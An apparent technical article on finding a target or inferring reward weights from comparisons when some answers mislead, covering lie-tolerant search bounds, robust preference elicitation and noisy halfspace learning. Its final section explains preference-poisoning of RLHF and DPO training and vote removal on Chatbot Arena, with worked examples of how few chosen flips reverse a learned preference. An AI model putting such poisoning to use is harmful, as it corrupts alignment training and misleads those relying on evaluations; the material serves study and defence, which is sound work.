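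Five bit questions separate 2⁵ = 32 candidates. Five threshold questions cut the list at five points and so separate only 6. Asking more doesn't help, because the number of repeats needed grows at the same rate as the batch. (Batches of fewer than 20 questions can do slightly better, again because of rounding.)

Adaptive questioning helps only a little with bit questions. The learner can stop repeating a question once one answer has come up more than *rQ* times, so at *r* = 0.1 it can settle up to nine digits and separate 512 candidates. It cannot settle more, because the answers about one digit contain no information about the others.

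Threshold questions overlap. If the number is below 300, it is also below 500, so later answers can contradict an earlier lie. Adaptive threshold questions work on lists of any length for every *r* below 1/3, the same limit as for unrestricted questions. Threshold questions are thus much stronger than the other kind when the learner can adapt, although they are weaker in a batch.

### Trusted and discarded answers

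In Dhagat and colleagues' strategy, the learner sorts the answers into those it trusts and those it discards. The strategy is easiest to follow with what they call tree questions. These ask about blocks of numbers, such as "Is the number between 8 and 11?", where every block is half of a larger one.

Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 15 and the target is 10.

1. The learner asks about 0–7 and hears no, then asks about 8–15 and hears yes. It trusts the yes.
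2. It asks about 8–11, and the labeler falsely says no. It asks about 12–15, and the labeler truthfully says no.
3. According to these answers, the number is in 8–15 but in neither half of it. At least one of the three answers is a lie, so the learner discards all three and returns to the full range.
4. The no about 0–7 still stands, so the learner asks only about 8–15. The labeler says yes, and the search is back where it was before the lie, three questions later.

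Dhagat and colleagues don't say explicitly that step 4 reuses the old answer, but their count depends on it. If the learner asked about 0–7 again, each lie could use up four questions, and the strategy would stop working once 1/4 of the answers were lies.

A false yes also uses up three questions. If the target is 13 and the labeler says yes to 8–11, the learner asks about 8–9 and then 10–11, gets two truthful noes, and discards the false yes along with them. Once the trusted block contains a single number, the learner keeps asking about that number until its questions run out, adding a trusted answer for each yes and removing one for each no.

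Every discarded group has at most three answers and at least one lie in it, so no more than 3*rQ* answers end up there. The other (1 − 3*r*)*Q* go towards the search, and each halving uses at most two. This gives the paper's bound for block questions:

$$Q = \left\lceil \frac{2\log N + 1}{1-3r} \right\rceil$$

For *N* = 2²⁰, the learner needs 59 questions at *r* = 0.1 and 410 at *r* = 0.3. It can't end on the wrong number. If it did, the trusted answers pointing to that number would be lies as well as the discarded ones, and together they would exceed the allowed share of lies.

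With threshold questions, a contradiction can use up four answers instead of three, because it takes two answers to enclose the target in an interval, one for each end. A simple version of the strategy therefore works only when *r* is below 1/4, and uses 2(log *N* + 1)/(1 − 4*r*) questions. To handle any *r* below 1/3, the learner confirms each interval several times before halving it again, so that nearly all contradictions involve at most three answers. The bound is then 8 log *N*/(1 − 3*r*)² questions, which *A Framework for Searching in Graphs in the Presence of Errors* later reduced to 4 ln *N*/(1 − 3*r*)².

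At *r* = 0.1 and *N* = 2²⁰, these formulas give 70 questions for the simple version, 327 for the careful one and 114 for the later improvement, so the simple version is the best choice. At *r* = 0.3 the simple version fails, and the bounds rise to 16,000 questions for the careful version and about 5,500 for the later improvement.

All of these strategies require knowing *r* beforehand. *Robust and adaptive search* gives one that doesn't. It asks threshold questions and finds the target after at most 2 log *N* + 4*k* of them, where *k* is the number of lies the labeler actually tells. For 2²⁰ candidates, that is at most 40 questions plus four per lie. Because each lie can add four questions, this bound also no longer guarantees that the search will finish when a quarter of the answers are false.

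### Parity questions

Questions asked in a batch can tolerate lies in up to 1/4 of the answers if each question combines many digits. Parity questions do this by asking whether an odd number of the digits in a chosen set are 1. Dhagat and colleagues remark that parity questions make linear error-correcting codes possible, which is why they work in a batch where bit questions fail.

If two numbers differ only in their seventh digit, only one of the 20 bit questions tells them apart. Half of all parity questions do, because half of them include the seventh digit in their set. Half of all parity questions also separate any other two different numbers, however many digits they differ in. A labeler who wants to hide the seventh digit therefore has to lie in about a quarter of the batch. With *N* = 2²⁰, asking all 1,048,575 possible parity questions works even when exactly 1/4 of the answers are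 lies. Dhagat and colleagues state that at this share the number of questions has to grow in proportion to *N*, so little improvement is possible.

Parity questions protect best against a liar, and a computer can answer them easily, but a person could hardly answer them about preferences. Suppose the digits stand for statements such as "I prefer short summaries", "I want sources named" and "I dislike jargon". The labeler would have to judge ten such statements and say whether an odd number are true of them, and a single slip would reverse the answer. If each judgment is wrong 10% of the time, independently, the parity is wrong about 45% of the time, so even a fairly reliable labeler would do little better than chance.

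Asking the labeler to compare two summaries doesn't avoid this, since a preference normally depends on how much better one summary is overall, not on whether a count is odd.

### Random errors and worst-case errors compared

If errors are independent and each answer is wrong with probability *p*, the learner needs about

$$\frac{\log N}{1-h(p)}, \qquad \text{where} \quad h(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p),$$

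questions, a result that *The entropy of lies* credits to Rényi. The function *h* is the binary entropy, with logarithms to base 2. It measures in bits how uncertain the learner is about whether a given answer is wrong, and rises from 0 at *p* = 0 to 1 at *p* = 1/2. Each answer then provides 1 − *h*(*p*) bits about the target. At *p* = 0.1 this is 0.531 bits, so 2²⁰ candidates take about 38 questions, plus some extra to make failure unlikely. Random errors never allow complete certainty, because every answer might happen to be wrong.

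For worst-case lies and adaptive questions, the number of bits per question in long games is also known exactly. Deppe, Maringer and Lebedev (2020), in *How to apply the rubber method for channels with feedback*, give it as

$$C(r) = \begin{cases} 1-h(r) & \text{if } 0 \le r \le r_c \\ (1-3r)\log\frac{1+\sqrt5}{2} & \text{if } r_c \le r \le \tfrac13 \end{cases} \qquad \text{with} \quad r_c = \frac{1}{3+\sqrt5} \approx 0.191.$$

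Joshi, McMorrow and colleagues (2025) restate this result in *Efficient and rate-optimal list-decoding in the presence of minimal feedback*. They credit Berlekamp with proving that no strategy can do better than the curve and with showing that its straight part can be reached. They credit Zigangirov with showing in 1976 that the curved part can be reached too.

| Share of wrong answers | Random errors: bits per question | Worst case, adaptive: bits per question | Random errors: questions for 2²⁰ candidates | Worst case, adaptive: questions for 2²⁰ candidates |
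|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 38 | 38 |
| 0.2 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 72 | 72 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.069 | 168 | 288 |
| 1/3 | 0.082 | 0 | 245 | Impossible |

The question counts are 20 divided by the long-run rate. In short games, rounding may help the learner. For example, a tenth of 29 answers is 2.9, which allows only two lies, and 29 questions are enough to find one number in a million when up to two answers are lies.

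When up to about 19% of answers are lies, an adaptive learner needs roughly the same number of questions whether an adversary chooses which answers to falsify or the errors are random. This follows from the counting bound. There are about $2^{h(r)Q}$ ways to place *rQ* lies among *Q* answers, and random errors at rate *r* usually produce about *rQ* wrong answers too, so the learner has to allow for roughly as many patterns in both cases. Compared with random errors, the adversary adds only about a tenth of a percent to the number of questions at 20%, but about 70% at 30%. From 1/3 onwards the learner can't succeed against the adversary at all, although it can still handle random errors at any rate below one half.

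The straight part of the curve comes from a scheme that Deppe and colleagues call the rubber method, after the eraser. In the question game, the learner can write the target as a string of yeses and noes that never has two noes in a row. It then repeatedly asks, "Do I have everything right so far, and is the next entry a yes?" After two noes in a row, it erases its last entry. Each lie uses up at most three answers, so at least *Q* − 3*rQ* answers go towards the target. The number of strings without two noes in a row grows by a factor of (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.62, with each added entry, so each entry is worth 0.694 bits.

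Asking questions in a batch takes more questions than choosing them adaptively, even when lies are rare. *Adversarial Channels with O(1)-Bit Partial Feedback* (2023) notes that adaptivity strictly improves the worst-case rate at every share of lies between 0 and 1/3. Nobody knows the best batch rate exactly. Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026) explain in *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels* that the best general guarantee is 1 − *h*(2*r*) bits per question, so a batch needs no more questions to handle a share *r* of lies than to handle random errors at twice that rate. At *r* = 0.1, this means about 72 questions are enough for 2²⁰ candidates, and a bound from 1977 shows that at least about 43 are needed. At *r* = 0.2, the corresponding figures are roughly 690 and 245.

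In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* presented a tighter version of the 1977 bound for every share of lies, found by an OpenAI model. Weisstein's *Binary Code* describes this as the first improvement to the general bound since 1977. Alrabiah and Guruswami also improved the bound, using an argument about quantum communication channels. Both results show that batches must be somewhat longer than the old bound required, but neither changes the limit of 1/4.

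### Getting past the limits

A learner can survive more lies if it only needs a short list that contains the target. Alrabiah and Guruswami recall that in this case even a batch of questions can come as close as desired to the random-error rate 1 − *h*(*r*), for every *r* below one half. The length of the list depends on how close the rate must be, but not on the number of candidates. This could suit preference elicitation well, because a learner with three possible reward functions left may find an option that all three rate highly. Joshi and colleagues give a computationally efficient way to produce such a list when the learner can adapt its questions slightly.

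The limit also rises if lies can go in only one direction. For example, a labeler who is too polite to criticise might sometimes approve a bad summary but never reject a good one. Deppe and colleagues show that an adaptive learner can tolerate any share *r* of such lies below 1/2, at a rate of at least (1 − 2*r*) × 0.694 bits per question. At *r* = 0.3 that is 0.278 bits, four times the rate when lies can go both ways. The learner doesn't need to know the direction in advance.

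Changing the form of the answer may be the most practical option. The three-candidate attack works because a yes or a no can be true for two of the three. Suppose the learner shows a summary and asks whether it is too short, too long or exactly the right length. If three lengths are still possible and the learner asks about the middle one, each answer is true for only one of them and counts against the other two. *A Framework for Searching in Graphs in the Presence of Errors* proves that questions of this kind find the target for every *r* below 1/2, in at most log *N*/(1 − *h*(*r*)) questions. With 30% of the answers false and 2²⁰ possible lengths, that is 168 questions, compared with about 288 for yes–no questions. The guarantee assumes that only one length is exactly right, so it doesn't cover a labeler who would be happy with anything from 150 to 200 words.

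## How many questions does goal inference need when some answers mislead?

A learner inferring someone's goals must first list the candidate goals, which the search game takes as given, and can then ask only for comparisons that a person can answer.

### Turning reward functions into a list

A simple way to describe a reward function over several features is a weighted sum. Each summary gets scores for accuracy, brevity, plain wording and so on, and its reward is

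$$r(x) = w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d,$$

where the *x*'s are the scores and the weights *w* express how much the labeler cares about each feature. Doubling every weight changes none of the true answers, so the learner has to fix the scale. It can do this by setting the weight on accuracy to 1 and measuring the other weights against it.

Suppose brevity is the only other feature, with weight *w*. Summary A scores 0.3 higher than summary B on accuracy, and B scores 0.6 higher on brevity. The labeler prefers A if 0.3 is more than 0.6*w*, so asking which summary they prefer amounts to asking whether *w* is below 0.5. With two unknown weights, a comparison divides the possible pairs of weights along a straight line. With three, the division is along a plane, and with more, along a hyperplane.

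To get a finite list, the learner lays a grid over the possible weights. If each of *d* unknown weights lies between 0 and 1 and the grid has resolution *e*, there are about $(1/e)^d$ candidates. Ten weights at a resolution of 0.1 give ten billion candidates. The base-2 logarithm of ten billion is 33.2, so the learner needs at least 34 truthful answers. By the counting bound, it needs at least 39 answers if one may be a lie, 44 for two lies, 48 for three and 73 for ten.

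The list is long, but the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of its length, *d* log(1/*e*). Halving the grid spacing for ten weights adds ten questions, and each new feature at a spacing of 0.1 adds about 3.3. Allowing for three lies therefore takes about as many extra questions as adding four features.

### Why the learner usually needs more

These figures are lower bounds, because real comparisons often divide the remaining candidates unevenly. If one summary is better than another on every feature, all the candidates imply the same answer and the learner gains nothing by asking. If the best available comparison always has a possible answer that leaves 90% of the candidates, even an honest labeler has to answer 219 questions in the worst case, instead of 34.

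A fixed set of options also limits what the learner can find out. With 25 summaries there are only 300 pairs to compare, and if two reward functions agree on all 300, the learner can't distinguish them however many questions it asks. This does no harm if the learner only has to choose among those 25 summaries, but it may matter if it later has to judge new ones.

The true weights may also fall between the grid points. Suppose the real weight on brevity is 0.54 and the nearest candidates are 0.5 and 0.6. An honest labeler will say the weight is above 0.52, which contradicts 0.5, and below 0.55, which contradicts 0.6. A learner that trusted every answer would drop both candidates. It can avoid this by tracking small regions of weights instead of single points, and dropping a region only when the answers rule out every point in it.

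A finer grid doesn't help if the reward function isn't a weighted sum. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) gives examples in which a person chooses between gambles according to cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and judge gains and losses differently. A learner that interprets the answers with a different theory of risk ends up with a set of possible utility functions that doesn't contain the true one.

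### Discarding a candidate after *k* + 1 contradictions

As in the number game, the learner counts the answers that contradict each candidate and discards a candidate only after *k* + 1 contradictions. The true candidate always survives if it is on the list. For its next question, the learner picks the available comparison that comes closest to halving the total of Berlekamp's weights.

The surviving candidates may not all be close together. Suppose there is one unknown weight and at most one lie, and the labeler says the weight is below 0.5, below 0.7 and above 0.6. Any weight below 0.5 contradicts only the last answer, and any weight between 0.6 and 0.7 contradicts only the first. Weights between 0.5 and 0.6 or above 0.7 contradict two answers, so the learner is left with two separate intervals.

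A computer can just about manage ten billion tallies, but 20 features at the same resolution would need 10²⁰. Methods for many features therefore describe the surviving weights by inequalities instead of listing them. If every answer is true, each one adds an inequality, and the weights that satisfy them all form a single polyhedron, a solid shape with flat sides. With up to three lies among 48 answers, there are 18,473 possible sets of false answers, and each may leave a different polyhedron.

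*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) describes how Bertsimas and O'Hair dealt with this in 2013. They gave each past answer a yes-or-no variable for whether it was flipped, and capped the number of flips. An optimisation program then searches over the weights and the flips together, so the learner doesn't have to list the 18,473 cases.

### Limiting total inconsistency instead of the number of lies

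Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, assume a limit on the total error across all answers. They had in mind decisions such as allocating scarce housing to homeless people, where an official can answer perhaps ten questions and the recommendation matters a great deal.

Their learner starts from a polyhedron of possible weights, for example all those between −1 and 1. Whenever the labeler picks option *x* over option *y* in question *t*, the learner keeps only weights that satisfy

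$$w \cdot (x-y) \ge -\epsilon_t, \qquad \text{with} \quad \epsilon_t \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t \le \Gamma.$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is the amount by which the labeler may have misjudged question *t*, and Γ is the maximum total of these amounts over all *T* questions. With Γ = 0, the learner trusts every answer. With Γ = 0.5, the labeler could be wrong on 50 pairs that differ by 0.01 in reward, or on one pair that differs by 0.5, but never on a pair that differs by 0.6.

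The two kinds of limit can lead to opposite conclusions. If the difference in reward in each question equals the distance between the true weight and the threshold, a learner with Γ = 0.15 that receives the three answers above (below 0.5, below 0.7, above 0.6) keeps every weight from 0.45 to 0.65. It keeps 0.55, which requires only two misjudgments of 0.05, and drops 0.05, which requires one misjudgment of 0.55. A learner that allows one lie of any size drops 0.55 and keeps 0.05.

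Vayanos and colleagues consider their limit more realistic and less cautious than a cap on the number of wrong answers, because it allows errors only where the labeler slightly prefers one option. It's also easier to compute with, because the weights that the answers haven't ruled out always form one polyhedron.

But a limit on total inconsistency gives little protection against a labeler who lies. If the true weight is 0.2 and the labeler says once that it is above 0.6, the misjudgment is 0.4, and a learner with Γ = 0.15 rules out the true weight. A lie budget of one would have kept it. An honest labeler who is unsure about many close pairs, however, may soon give more wrong answers than a lie budget allows while using little of Γ. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* treats these as different kinds of inconsistency and allows for wrong answers by letting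 a fixed share of the comparisons be false.

Someone still has to choose Γ. Vayanos and colleagues assume that random shocks with standard deviation σ disturb the labeler's judgment of each option, and they set

$$\Gamma = 2\sigma\sqrt{T}\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(2p-1),$$

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, used for normal distributions, and *p* is the desired probability that the limit holds. They use *p* = 0.9. The square root comes from adding up shocks that partly cancel, but the misjudgments in the formula above can't be negative and so can't cancel. With ten questions this probably does no harm, because Γ is more than twice as large as the average total of misjudgments can be. In a survey of 100 fairly close pairs, however, the random shocks alone could exceed Γ by about a third on average.

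### Minimax regret

After the last answer, many weights are usually still possible, and the learner has to recommend something anyway. One cautious rule is to pick the option whose lowest possible reward is highest. Another is minimax regret. The regret of an option is the reward that the labeler loses by getting it instead of their favourite. The learner works out the largest regret that each option could have under the remaining weights and recommends the option for which this is smallest:

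$$\min_{x}\; \max_{w}\; \Big( \max_{x'} \, w \cdot x' - w \cdot x \Big).$$

Suppose the learner has narrowed the possibilities to a labeler who mainly wants accuracy and one who mainly wants brevity.

| Summary | Reward if accuracy matters most | Reward if brevity matters most | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 10 |

The learner recommends B, which is neither labeler's first choice. It hasn't identified which labeler it has, but for either one, B is worth at most 2 less than their first choice.

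This also changes which question is worth asking. A comparison that splits the remaining weights exactly in half is useless if both halves lead to the same recommendation. Vayanos and colleagues choose each question as if it were the last:

1. For every available pair, consider each possible answer and find the weights that would remain.
2. Find the recommendation with the smallest largest regret for those weights.
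3. Score the pair by the answer that leaves more regret.
4. Ask about the pair with the lowest score.

Looking only one question ahead isn't always optimal, but planning the whole adaptive sequence is much harder. The paper's method plans all the questions in a batch together. Ten two-answer questions have 1,024 possible sequences of answers, so the program starts with a few and adds others only when they would change the result.

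Questions may not help at all under the rule that maximises the lowest possible reward. Vayanos and colleagues prove that they don't help when the learner can blend options in any proportion, as when dividing a budget. Some possible weights are so unfavourable that even a learner who knew them could do no better than the safest blend chosen without any questions, so asking questions can't raise the reward the learner can guarantee. The proof doesn't carry over to regret, or to a choice from a short list.

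### How well it works in simulations

Vayanos and colleagues simulated 50 labelers in each of several settings and compared their method with random questions and four published methods. They measured the reward that the learner could guarantee, on a scale where 0 is the guarantee with no questions and 1 is the guarantee when the learner knows the true weights. These are the results for the worst-off of the 50 labelers, averaged over the settings, using the version of the method that maximises the lowest possible reward:

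| Method | After 5 questions | After 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Vayanos and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Random questions | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Sauré and Vielma's ellipsoidal method | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Bertsimas and O'Hair's method | 0.34 | 0.40 |

The comparison favours the new method somewhat, since it was the only one designed to maximise this number. Its advantage is smaller when measured by the labelers' actual rankings of the options. After ten questions, the new method's recommendation had an average rank of 4.3, compared with 4.0 for the ellipsoidal method, which keeps a probability distribution over the weights and does not specifically target the worst case. But for the worst-off labeler, the new method's recommendation ranked about 14th and the ellipsoidal method's about 19th. With the regret version, the worst-off labeler's largest regret was 0.38 of its starting value, averaged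 over surveys of different lengths, compared with 0.77 for random questions.

The paper then uses more realistic options. From records of 22,165 homeless adults, Vayanos and colleagues generated 25 policies for allocating housing and described each by 17 features, such as how many people it keeps housed and how outcomes differ by race. The labelers were again simulated. When they made no errors, seven questions were enough to recommend every labeler's favourite policy. When σ was 0.025, the worst recommendation after seven or more questions ranked between fourth and sixth, and when σ was 0.05, it ranked between third and seventh.

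Extra questions helped much less when the labelers made errors. Without errors, the largest possible regret fell from 0.41 of its starting value after five questions to 0.23 after ten. With errors at σ = 0.025, it was 0.49 after both five and ten questions. This is probably because the method raises Γ with every question, so each new answer also loosens the limits set by earlier ones. The guarantee was also quite pessimistic, since the highest actual regret for any simulated labeler after ten questions was 0.11.

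The method still performed well when its assumed σ was slightly wrong, but the tests changed σ by only 0.005. When the learner had assumed no errors, even that change moved the worst recommendation after seven questions from first to third place. The simulated errors were always random shocks. The method is designed for the least helpful answers that Γ allows, but none of these experiments included a labeler who lied about a clear preference.

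### A test with real people

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tried the method on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers compared policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients get a critical care bed. The 25 policies had 16 features each, including the years of life saved and the survival rate in each age group.

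Since nobody knows a real person's weights, the researchers had the workers judge the recommendations. Each worker answered ten questions chosen by the method and ten random ones, with three unrelated puzzles in between to clear their memory. Roughly half the workers got the random questions first. The computer then used the same cautious rule to recommend a policy from each set of answers, and asked the worker which of the two they preferred. Any difference therefore came from the choice of questions.

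After removing people who answered too fast or gave nonsensical replies, Johnston and colleagues had 193 workers. In the final comparison, 38 were indifferent, some because both recommendations were the same policy. Of the other 155, 94 preferred the recommendation from the chosen questions and 61 preferred the one from the random questions. The paper describes this as 21% more users, which is the difference in percentage points between 60.6% and 39.4%. If workers had picked at random, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

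That is a real improvement, but much smaller than the simulations might suggest. The gap in guaranteed reward was also smaller, at 0.60 against 0.52. Johnston and colleagues chose a rather high σ of 0.1 because they couldn't measure the true one, which may have made the method too cautious. They don't claim that either recommendation was the worker's favourite among the 25. About half the workers said they worked in healthcare, and the others may not have had firm views about critical care. Nobody had a reason to mislead the system, so the experiment tests the method only on ordinary inconsistency.

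### Learning a dividing line from noisy answers

Other research studies how well a learner can predict new answers. We can apply it to comparisons by subtracting one summary's scores from the other's, which turns each pair into a point $x-y$ in *d*-dimensional space. The sign of $w \cdot (x-y)$ gives the true answer, so finding the weights $w$ means finding the flat boundary between the points where that answer is yes and those where it is no. Computer scientists call this boundary a linear separator and the region on one side a halfspace.

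If answers are truthful and the points are spread evenly enough in all directions, a learner that chooses its questions needs on the order of *d* log(1/ε) of them to predict all but a fraction ε of new answers correctly (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025, *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*). A learner that takes random questions needs on the order of *d*/ε. For ten features (*d* = 10) and an error of 1%, that is about 66 and 1,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. The first formula is again the logarithm of the number of candidates on a grid.

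Worst-case noise barely changes the number of questions needed, but it weakens the guarantee on the error. Let opt be the share of all pairs on which the best separator disagrees with the labeler's answers. Efficient methods reach an error of at most a constant times opt, plus ε. An adversary who corrupts 5% of the pairs can therefore cause an error of several times 5%, and asking more questions won't remove it.

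This limit applies to the share of wrong answers across all the pairs that might come up, while a lie fraction is the share among the answers the learner receives. An adaptive learner asks mostly about close pairs because it can already predict the answers to the clear ones. If the 5% of wrong answers all fall among the closest tenth of pairs, half the answers to those pairs are wrong.

The 2025 paper concerns separators that don't pass through the origin. Questions like "Is this summary good enough to publish?" produce these because the answer may nearly always be no, while simple comparisons don't because swapping the two options reverses the answer. If the rarer answer to the publishing question occurs for a share *p* of summaries, the learner has to ask roughly 1/*p* questions to get that answer even once.

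What happens next depends on whether the learner can invent its own questions:

- With label queries, it can only pick from a pool of existing summaries. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that it needs about *d*/*p* answers, up to logarithmic factors, unless the pool is exponentially large. In many dimensions, one good summary says very little about where the next one is, so the learner has to start the search over about *d* times.
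- With membership queries, it can ask about a summary with any combination of scores. Once it has found a good one, it can vary the scores a little and see when the answer changes. It pays the cost of 1/*p* only once, plus *d* times a power of log(1/ε).

With 100 features and one good summary in a hundred, that is the difference between a search of about 10,000 questions and one of about 100. If the learner has a few good summaries from earlier data, it can skip the search.

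A person may not be able to answer an invented question, though. Johnston and colleagues used outcomes of simulated policies because an arbitrary combination of features might not match any policy that could exist. Questions about summaries with extremely high scores are also risky. Such summaries almost never occur, so an adversary can falsify every answer about them and still corrupt only a tiny share of all answers. If the labeler always answered truthfully, the learner could find the rare answer quickly by asking these questions.

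Under Massart noise, each answer's chance of error is at most η. For this setting, Chandrasekaran and colleagues give an efficient method whose predictions disagree with the labeler's noisy answers at most a fraction η + ε of the time. It needs on the order of $1/(\gamma\epsilon)^2$ random questions, ignoring logarithmic factors, where γ is the smallest difference in reward between the two options in any pair, on a suitable scale. This number doesn't depend on the number of features, and it matches the best known for an efficient method when all answers have the same chance of error.

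The ceiling η matters more than the labeler's actual error rate. If η is 30% but the labeler errs only 5% of the time on average, the guarantee still allows the learned separator to disagree with 30% of the labeler's answers, so it could be wrong on a quarter of all pairs. There is strong evidence that no efficient method of this type can do better.

All these results rely on assumptions about the data that may not hold for real comparisons. Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that the points follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, but real features can be correlated. Longer summaries, for example, tend to be more detailed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues allow any distribution but exclude near ties, which are the pairs an adaptive learner would want to ask about. Their questions are also random, so the result doesn't show what a learner could gain by choosing which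 questions to ask.

### Why errors near ties matter less

People make most of their mistakes on close calls. Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026), in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, point out that paid online labelers tend to agree on typical examples and answer almost at random on ambiguous ones. They contrast these labelers with ones who don't look at the question and err equally often on both kinds of example.

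Errors of the first kind do far less damage. The paper looks at yes-or-no questions where one answer is rare, and uses a simple method that averages the feature scores of the examples that got the rare answer. This average points from the common side of the boundary towards the rare side. A false answer close to the boundary hardly changes it, because that example already lies in roughly the right direction. False answers from far inside the common side pull the average back to the middle.

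With 1,000 features, a target error of 1% and a rarer answer that occurs about 1% of the time, the method needs on the order of 110,000 random examples if labeling errors become less common away from the boundary. If labeling errors are equally common everywhere, the best known efficient method needs on the order of ten million. Both figures omit constants and logarithmic factors and assume normally distributed data. Answers near the boundary may be wrong almost half the time, but the errors are still random, so a labeler who chooses which close calls to get wrong could do more harm.

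A learner that only has to make a good choice is better protected, even when an adversary places the errors. Suppose it runs a knockout among *n* options, comparing its current favourite with each remaining option in turn and switching whenever the labeler prefers the newcomer. If the sizes of the labeler's misjudgments add up to at most Γ, the final favourite's reward is within Γ of the best. When the best option comes up, it either becomes the favourite or loses to an option that is worse by the size of that misjudgment. After that, only further misjudgments can lower the favourite's reward, each by its own size.

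For 100 options, the knockout takes 99 comparisons, while being certain of the best option despite up to ten lies takes 1,099. If all ten lies are on pairs that differ by at most 0.01 in reward, the knockout's winner is at most 0.1 worse than the best option. The loss can be far larger if even one lie reverses a clear preference.

Small errors in the estimated weights can cause even smaller regret. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026) considers a learner that can choose any option at a fixed distance from the origin of feature space. If the true and estimated weights are both scaled to length 1 and lie a distance ε apart, the regret is exactly ε²/2, so an error of 0.1 gives a regret of 0.005.

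The paper also warns that low regret on one set of options doesn't mean the learner has found the right weights, and that the guarantee generally doesn't carry over to another set. In the example with three summaries, the learner could safely recommend B without knowing whether the labeler wanted accuracy or brevity. If the labeler later has to choose between only A and C, that recommendation doesn't help, and the wrong choice has a regret of 9 or 10.

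## How much damage do a few chosen errors do to methods built for random noise?

Random errors do fairly little damage to reward models. *Aligning to Illusions* reported that swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. An attacker who flips the same number of labels, or far fewer, can pick the comparisons where a false answer does the most harm, and neither the Bradley–Terry model nor DPO accounts for errors chosen this way.

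### What one flipped label does

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculate how flipping a label affects a simple version of DPO. They assume a log-linear model, which scores each reply by a weighted sum of its features and chooses replies with probability proportional to the exponential of the score.

Suppose the labeler picked reply A over reply B. Let Δ be A's features minus B's, let *p* be the probability that this answer has under the current weights, and let β be a fixed training setting. The comparison then pulls the weights in the direction Δ with strength β(1 − *p*). The pull is strongest when the answer is a surprise. After a flip, the comparison pulls the opposite way with strength β*p*. The total change is

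$$\beta(1-p)\,\Delta-(-\beta p\,\Delta)=\beta\,\Delta,$$

and *p* has dropped out. The gradient, which is the sum of all these pulls with the sign reversed, therefore shifts by the same vector whatever the current weights are. The effects of several flips simply add up.

Suppose labelers make 1,000 comparisons between a longer and a shorter summary, and the only feature is the difference in length, which is always the same. They pick the longer one 520 times, so training produces a slight preference for length. If 50 random labels flip, about 26 come from the 520 and 24 from the 480. These mostly cancel, leaving 518 answers for the longer summaries and 482 for the shorter ones. If an attacker instead flips 50 of the 520, the split becomes 470 to 530, and the trained model prefers shorter summaries. Flipping 21 of the 520 would be enough to reverse the preference. Random errors would have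 to flip half of all the answers to erase the lead on average.

The attacker needs more flips to reverse the majority in a bigger dataset, but they make up about the same share of the comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons and the same 52% majority, the attacker needs 201 flips, or about 2%.

With many features, the shifts point in different directions. If 100 shifts of equal length point in unrelated directions, their sum is only about 10 times as long as one of them, but if they all point the same way, it is 100 times as long. Yang and colleagues turn this into a limit on what an attacker can do. If no shift is longer than *B*, and the cosine of the angle between any two shifts is at most μ, then *K* flips move the gradient by at most

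$$B\sqrt{K+\mu K(K-1)}.$$

For 100 flips and μ = 0.2, the limit is about 46*B*, so even a modest overlap between comparisons helps the attacker a lot. To produce a particular target model, the flips must cancel the pull of the clean data at that model's weights. No choice of *K* flips can produce the target exactly if that pull is longer than the limit, and an attack may or may not exist if it is shorter. Finding the smallest set of flips is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but approximate methods may still find a set that works.

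### Removing, flipping and adding answers

Some researchers measure an attack by the number of answers it removes, and others by the number it flips or adds, so these budgets aren't comparable. If we leave out the common factor βΔ, removing an answer that had probability *p* takes away a pull of 1 − *p*, and adding the opposite answer contributes a pull of *p*. A flip does both, for a total of 1. One flip therefore does about as much as two removals when the two options are evenly matched, but removing an upset that had a probability of only 5% does 95% as much as flipping it.

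Anyone who can vote can add answers, but removing or flipping recorded answers requires access to the dataset or some influence over how its owners clean it. A labeler without either can have the same effect as a flip by answering falsely from the start.

### Removing votes from a leaderboard

Much of the evidence comes from language model leaderboards, because their operators publish many of the votes and use the Bradley–Terry formula directly. On Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits a score to each model, analogous to a reward, and ranks the models by score.

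Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that making 10% of the votes poor quality can move models by up to five places in the ranking. These votes could come from visitors who didn't care or from people promoting a particular model.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, instead searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for the most influential ones, removed a few and refitted the scores. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five, and removing two, or 0.003%, moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. In those two votes, it had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have an especially large effect on the scores. The voters need not have been dishonest, since they may just have had unusual tastes.

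The gap between 0.003% and 10% exaggerates the difference between chosen and random errors. Huang and colleagues describe the random votes in the earlier work as coin tosses, which would match the original votes about half the time, so only about 5% of the votes changed. Zhao and colleagues also tracked three particular models, while Huang and colleagues counted any change at the top, where two models were almost tied.

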